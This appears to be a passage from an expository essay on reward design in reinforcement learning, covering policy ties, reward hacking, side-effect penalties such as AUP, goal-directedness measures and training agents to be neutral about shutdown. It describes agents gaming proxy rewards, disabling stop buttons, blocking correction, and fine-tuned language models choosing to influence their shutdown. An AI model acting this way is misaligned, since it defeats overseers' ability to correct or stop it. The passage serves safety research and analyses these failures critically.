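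$$J(\text{open, shut}) + J(\text{shut, open}) = J(\text{open, open}) + J(\text{shut, shut}).$$

If both acceptable policies have the highest value $M$, the left-hand side is $2M$. No policy is worth more than $M$, so the two unacceptable policies must also be worth $M$. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure, and also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The tie among policies that reach the goal is a different kind of problem, because a step cost or a penalty for the vase would express the finer task. That gap comes from the designer's choice of reward, not from a limit on what rewards can express.

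To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small problems, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets were expressible under the looser definition than under the strict one, and sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. Random sets are probably less orderly than the tasks people have in mind, so these results are weak evidence of how often real designers meet the problem.

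They also ran an experiment in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves go sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With a reward computed for this task, Q-learning soon found one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. More training would not have helped, because the usual reward made those policies optimal.

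The algorithm that computes such rewards solves a linear program and detects when no suitable reward exists. It compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in a single action. It runs in polynomial time, but the designer must know the environment and list the acceptable policies. A designer who could do that for a household robot would have little need to train it. Abel and colleagues also prove that some reward may express a task in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

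### Ties and reward hacking

An agent that breaks a vase because of a tie and one that breaks it to earn more reward do the same damage, but they call for different remedies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let $J_p$ and $J_t$ be the values of a policy under the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

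$$J_p(\pi') > J_p(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_t(\pi') < J_t(\pi).$$

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one, but the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty because cleaning it doesn't change the proxy reward.

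The goal reward resembles the second proxy. It gives every proper policy the same value, so on that set of policies it is what Skalse and colleagues call trivial. A trivial proxy isn't hackable with respect to any true reward, since it never ranks one policy above another. But a reward of zero for everything is also trivial, so being unhackable in this sense offers no protection. The definition of hacking covers only changes of policy that raise the proxy reward, and an agent can switch from a good policy to a much worse one while its proxy reward stays the same.

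Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it turns some strict preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or splits a tie. If the designer of the three-action problem wants the agent to arrive in as few steps as possible on average, the goal reward is a simplification among stationary policies. It gives a value of 1 to every policy except Wait, which never arrives and has a value of 0. It therefore correctly ranks Wait last but doesn't distinguish faster policies from slower ones among the rest.

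Adding detail to a reward can make it hackable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the variable route described earlier has a higher value than the steady route. But a designer who wants the shortest average time prefers the steady route, which is one step faster on average. The discounted reward is hackable with respect to this designer's wishes, while the plain goal reward gives the two routes the same value. In the parcel example, adding a step cost without a charge for the vase has the same effect.

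Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs are very rare if the agent can follow any stationary policy, including random ones. If neither reward is trivial, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. This is easiest to see when the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst. Any other policy then has the same proxy value as some mixture of the two, and the same true value as some possibly different mixture. If the mixtures differ, one halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable.

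This argument doesn't apply to the plain goal reward and the average number of steps, because they are undiscounted. Any chance of waiting forever makes the average number of steps infinite, so the average doesn't change continuously as a mixture shifts from Go to Wait. If every failed run goes on forever, a policy that is less likely to arrive than another has an infinite average number of steps. It therefore can't be the faster of the two, so the goal reward and the average number of steps are an unhackable pair.

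For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the deterministic ones, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The proof relies on the fact that if a reward changes gradually until two policies swap order, they must tie in value at some point. But a designer can't choose freely which policies to tie. In a problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, a reward can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. In each of these 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without tying all four.

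Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values. They add that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank such a policy too low.

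### When indifference to time is intended

In formal specification, people often tie all arrival times on purpose. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, has an operator for "eventually". A run satisfies "eventually at the goal" whether it gets there after two steps or two million. Proving that a program always terminates is useful even without knowing how long it takes, and the programmer can study its speed separately. Researchers have proposed variants of this logic for giving tasks to reinforcement learning agents. For someone who means exactly "eventually", the argument's second premise is false, and the goal reward leaves no gap in the specification.

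This defence works as long as someone deals with speed separately. A software engineer who has proved termination still measures the running time before release. But a robot that learns from a goal reward learns its behaviour directly from the specification, and nobody checks its speed unless the designer adds a test. The logic can also express time limits. Abel and colleagues mention a task in which the agent should either reach the goal safely within thirty steps or reach a subgoal within twenty. Specifying this task means deciding how much delay to accept, which the plain goal reward leaves out.

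### Whether something else decides

The third premise is the weakest, because training always involves more than an objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that a reward need not become the goal of the agent it trains. For methods that adjust a policy directly, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash, for example, strengthens its habits of recognising and picking up trash, without necessarily making the reward its goal.

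Turner considers an agent that receives a reward if and only if it reaches a goal state. Selecting for high reward then also selects for reaching the goal and, if the goal is the only red object around, for reaching red objects. All three objectives fit the training data, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue elsewhere.

On Turner's view, a trained agent acts from habits that training has strengthened. It need not survey all the optimal policies, find them equal and pick one at random, as the tie is commonly pictured. A robot that happened to take short routes early in training may keep taking them out of habit. This helps the designer only if the habit is a good one, and training also produced PolarZero's needlessly long runs. On the same view, breaking the tie with a step cost doesn't guarantee short routes, since the agent need not come to care about speed.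 The cost would still change which habits the training strengthens, and in PolarZero it shortened the runs.

Treating all tied policies as equally likely would also be a mistake. In a 2023 argument about agents that avoid being shut down, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar similarly assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in training, even if these functions differ completely in situations the agent hasn't met. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that agents generalise from what they have learned. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. In the same way, a robot that learned to avoid lamps and bowls will probably avoid the vase, although the goal reward permits both routes. This objection limits what one can infer from the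 number of bad tied policies, but it doesn't show that a robot will avoid the vase if its training never gave it a reason to avoid fragile objects.

### Whether exact ties are rare

Two real routes almost never have exactly the same chance of success. Suppose the robot arrives with probability 0.9999 if it walks past the vase and 0.9998 if it goes around, perhaps because it has more chances to trip on the longer route. Then there is no tie, and one could say that the argument's first premise is false.

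But the robot's reward now strictly favors breaking the vase. The reward still leaves out the vase, so an irrelevant difference of 0.0001 decides the route. If that difference favored the other route, the vase would survive by luck. With a penalty of 0.3 for breaking the vase, the two routes would be worth 0.6999 and 0.9998, so the designer's preference is about 3,000 times as large as the difference that overrides it. Near-ties therefore matter for the same reason as exact ties, and near a tie the proxy can easily be hackable.

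Exact ties are also common in the models that designers use. In a simulated maze without traps, every policy that keeps trying is certain to reach the goal, and in a set of arithmetic problems, every correct answer earns the same reward. An agent trained on either has no small differences in reward to help it choose among those policies or answers.

### Penalties for side effects

The charge for the vase works only if the designer thinks of vases. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study penalties that don't require such a list. Their standard example is an agent that breaks furniture because it earns a reward for crossing a room quickly. One method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other objectives. With $n$ auxiliary rewards, the agent receives

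$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose the only auxiliary reward is for bringing an intact vase to the kitchen, and the robot could currently earn 0.8 from it. Breaking the vase lowers this to 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.08. If the other steps leave the 0.8 unchanged, the route past the vase is worth 0.92 and the route around it is worth 1, so the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the route around it. The auxiliary rewards needn't involve vases. In the original work on AUP, the agent behaved cautiously even with auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to each state.

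AUP doesn't prevent delay, however, because it compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. Without a discount factor, waiting 1,000 steps and then going around the vase is still worth 1. If the penalty on every route exceeds the reward for delivery, staying put forever becomes the best policy. A designer who uses AUP to protect the vase therefore needs something else to discourage late delivery.

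Turner and colleagues justify such penalties by imagining that the agent will learn the true objective later. At each step there is a probability $p$ that a person reveals it, and until then the agent knows only a probability distribution over possible rewards $R$. They prove that the best policy in the meantime maximises

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)],$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is the average reward under the agent's present uncertainty. The second is how well it could do from state $s$ if it learned the true reward there. They compare this with a driver who has no passenger yet and waits where many likely customers are within easy reach. A robot that isn't sure whether anyone cares about the vase has a similar reason to leave it whole, since it can break a vase later but can't unbreak one.

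In this model the penalty weight is $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for $p = 0.01$ and 1 for $p = 0.5$. The agent should therefore be more careful the sooner it expects to learn the true objective. Turner and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in one passage, but $p/(1-p)$ approaches zero as $p$ does. This limit also fits their result that an agent expecting to wait forever for the correction can do no better than maximise the average reward.

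Relative reachability, an older method, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Both it and AUP reduced side effects in small grid worlds built to test AI safety. AUP later worked in much larger environments with a single, uninformative auxiliary reward. To evaluate their own criterion, Turner and colleagues let agents act for ten steps in two of the grid worlds before revealing the true reward. The score was the true reward collected so far plus the most the agent could still earn from where it stood. They regard the results as support for the criterion. Such a score tests whether an agent kept its options open only for the rewards that the researchers thought to include.

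Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that keeps its options open, so that it can pursue many objectives, may prevent people from correcting it. Their model avoids this by assuming that the person's message arrives whatever the agent does. If the agent could block the message, this penalty would not necessarily stop it from doing so.

### What arrival shows about an agent's aims

A robot that wanders a maze at random gets out every time, so getting out every time doesn't show that a robot is trying to. An agent can also try hard and still lose. Adam Shimi's *Focus* (2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it is no less directed at winning.

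Shimi proposes to measure how much a system is trying to reach a goal, separately from how good it is at reaching it. For a set $G$ of goal states, the steps are:

1. Define a reward of 1 in the states of $G$ and 0 in all others.
2. Collect every policy that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including the policies of partly trained agents.
3. Choose a distance between policies, such as the number of states in which two deterministic policies act differently.
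4. The closer the system's policy is to the collected set, the greater its focus on $G$.

If a run ends on arrival and there is no discount factor, the reward in step 1 is the goal reward. Every policy that is certain to arrive is then optimal, and learning could produce many of them. Under the measure, the wandering robot is therefore about as focused on the exit as one that walks straight to it. The same is true of a robot that waits forever, because undiscounted Q-learning can end with three equal estimates and choose waiting. Adding a discount factor to step 1 would remove the tie between these robots only for agents with enough training.

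One reader of the post raised another difficulty, using a long chain of states in which the agent can move on or return to the start. An agent trained to reach state $k$ and another trained to reach state $k+1$ may act differently in only one state. In a very long chain, that state is a negligible share of the total, so each agent is almost fully focused on the other's goal. Shimi replied that behaviour alone may not distinguish two such goals.

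Another reader pointed out that a system that only fetches bananas would count as fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi accepts that a larger goal always gets at least as much focus as a smaller one it contains. If every state is a goal, every policy has maximal focus. He therefore wants to give less weight to goals that are easier to satisfy. The reader suggested testing the system in many environments and using its lowest score. The banana-fetcher would score low in an environment with no bananas and a chess position it could win in one move, because it wouldn't play the winning move.

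The definition also needs a minimum amount of training, because otherwise any policy counts as "produced by learning" if an agent starts with it and learns nothing. Shimi first suggested that the training should update the value of every state at least once. A reader objected that in Go, an agent that had visited every state would already be extremely capable, which brings competence back into the measure.

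The suggestion to vary the environment works well for the maze, because arrival is better evidence of an aim when the agent could easily have failed to arrive. If the robot starts in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end and a pit at the other, a robot that moves left or right at random leaves through the exit only half the time, while one that is trying to get out always does. The same approach can distinguish Turner's two descriptions of what an agent has learned. If the goal was the only red object in training, the experimenter can place a red object somewhere else and see where the agent goes.

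### Agents without preferences about how long they run

Agents can also lack preferences about time in a different sense. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training advanced agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they don't resist shutdown. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, so its length depends on when the agent shuts down, not when it reaches a goal. Such an agent can still prefer to deliver a parcel sooner, as long as it shuts down at the same time in both trajectories.

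They define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it chooses randomly. A tie in the reward isn't enough to produce random choices, since a learning algorithm may settle on one of the tied options by chance. Thornley and colleagues therefore reward variety directly. The agent goes through a series of short runs in the same environment. In run $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

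$$\lambda^{\,N_i(l) - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $N_i(l)$ is the number of earlier runs of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the greatest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of length $l$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have if it had used all lengths equally. With $\lambda = 0.9$, two possible lengths and four long runs so far, the factor is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for another long run and $0.9^{-2} \approx 1.23$ for a short one.

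The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. The best it can do is randomise. For a series of two runs in which it collects all the coins available and chooses the long run with probability $q$, the expected total is

$$1 + \left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right]\sqrt{\lambda} + \frac{2q(1-q)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, this is 1.95 if it always chooses the same length and reaches a maximum of 2.00 if it chooses each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for series of any length above one, the optimal policies choose all lengths equally often and collect as many coins as possible within each.

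In their main grid world, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 4 more. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 3 in a long run. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, using 131,072 runs for each agent. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often. They measured usefulness by the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

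| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward for varied lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An entropy of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the long run about 97% of the time. The new reward therefore changed the choice of length almost completely and reduced usefulness only slightly. It doesn't need exact values of $m$ to work. When one length had a coin worth 1 and the other had a coin worth between 0.1 and 10, and the reward didn't correct for the difference, neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agents chose each length at least about 11% of the time.

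If an agent is indifferent between two options in the usual sense, a slight improvement to one makes it choose that one. The goal reward produces this kind of tie, since going now and going after 1,000 steps are both worth 1, and an extra reward of 0.01 for either would break the tie. An agent trained on varied lengths should behave differently. It should choose randomly between a short run and a long run when each has a coin worth 1, and still choose randomly when the long run's coin is worth 2, although it prefers that long run to the one with a coin worth 1.

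Indifference can't produce this pattern. If the agent were indifferent between the short run and each of the long ones, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long ones. Philosophers call the alternative a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, so they can't be represented by assigning a single number to each run. Thornley and colleagues found the parts of the pattern in separate agents, each trained in its own grid world, so the claim that one agent would show all of them was still a prediction.

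Choosing randomly whether to resist shutdown would be bad, but Thornley and colleagues argue that it won't happen. Outside simple grid worlds, an agent can make some run lengths more or less likely, but it can't fix the length. They argue that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Similarly, someone happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream flavour won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

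The earlier example of an agent that can remove the risk of interruption shows how this would work. Going directly to the goal takes 10 steps, and disabling the stop button first takes 15 in total. Suppose a shutdown at any later time remains possible under both plans. If it comes before step 10, neither plan has succeeded. If it comes at step 12, only the direct plan has. If it comes after step 15, both have, but the direct plan was faster. The direct plan is at least as good for every time of shutdown and better for some, so the agent leaves the button alone, whereas an agent that maximises its probability of success would disable it.

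In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in an unfamiliar setting, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. After training, these averages were 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. These are large changes, but the trained models still chose to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that behaved as the theory predicts would never do so in this setting.

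Thorstad objects that neutrality about length can make agents much less useful. These experiments measure usefulness relative to the length the agent chose, so the measure leaves out coins the agent missed by ending its run early. In the main grid world, an agent that always takes the long run and its coin gets 3, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 2.5. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins, if the agent keeps randomising. Thornley and colleagues deliberately exclude this loss from their measure because an agent that valued longer runs might resist shutdown. When they say their method adds only a small burden, they mean that it needs few additional training runs.

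The disagreement is partly about which interruptions an agent should prevent. A robot that is neutral about when it shuts down has no more reason to fix a loose power cable than to disable the stop button, so it leaves both alone. A designer who wants the cable fixed has to specify that separately.
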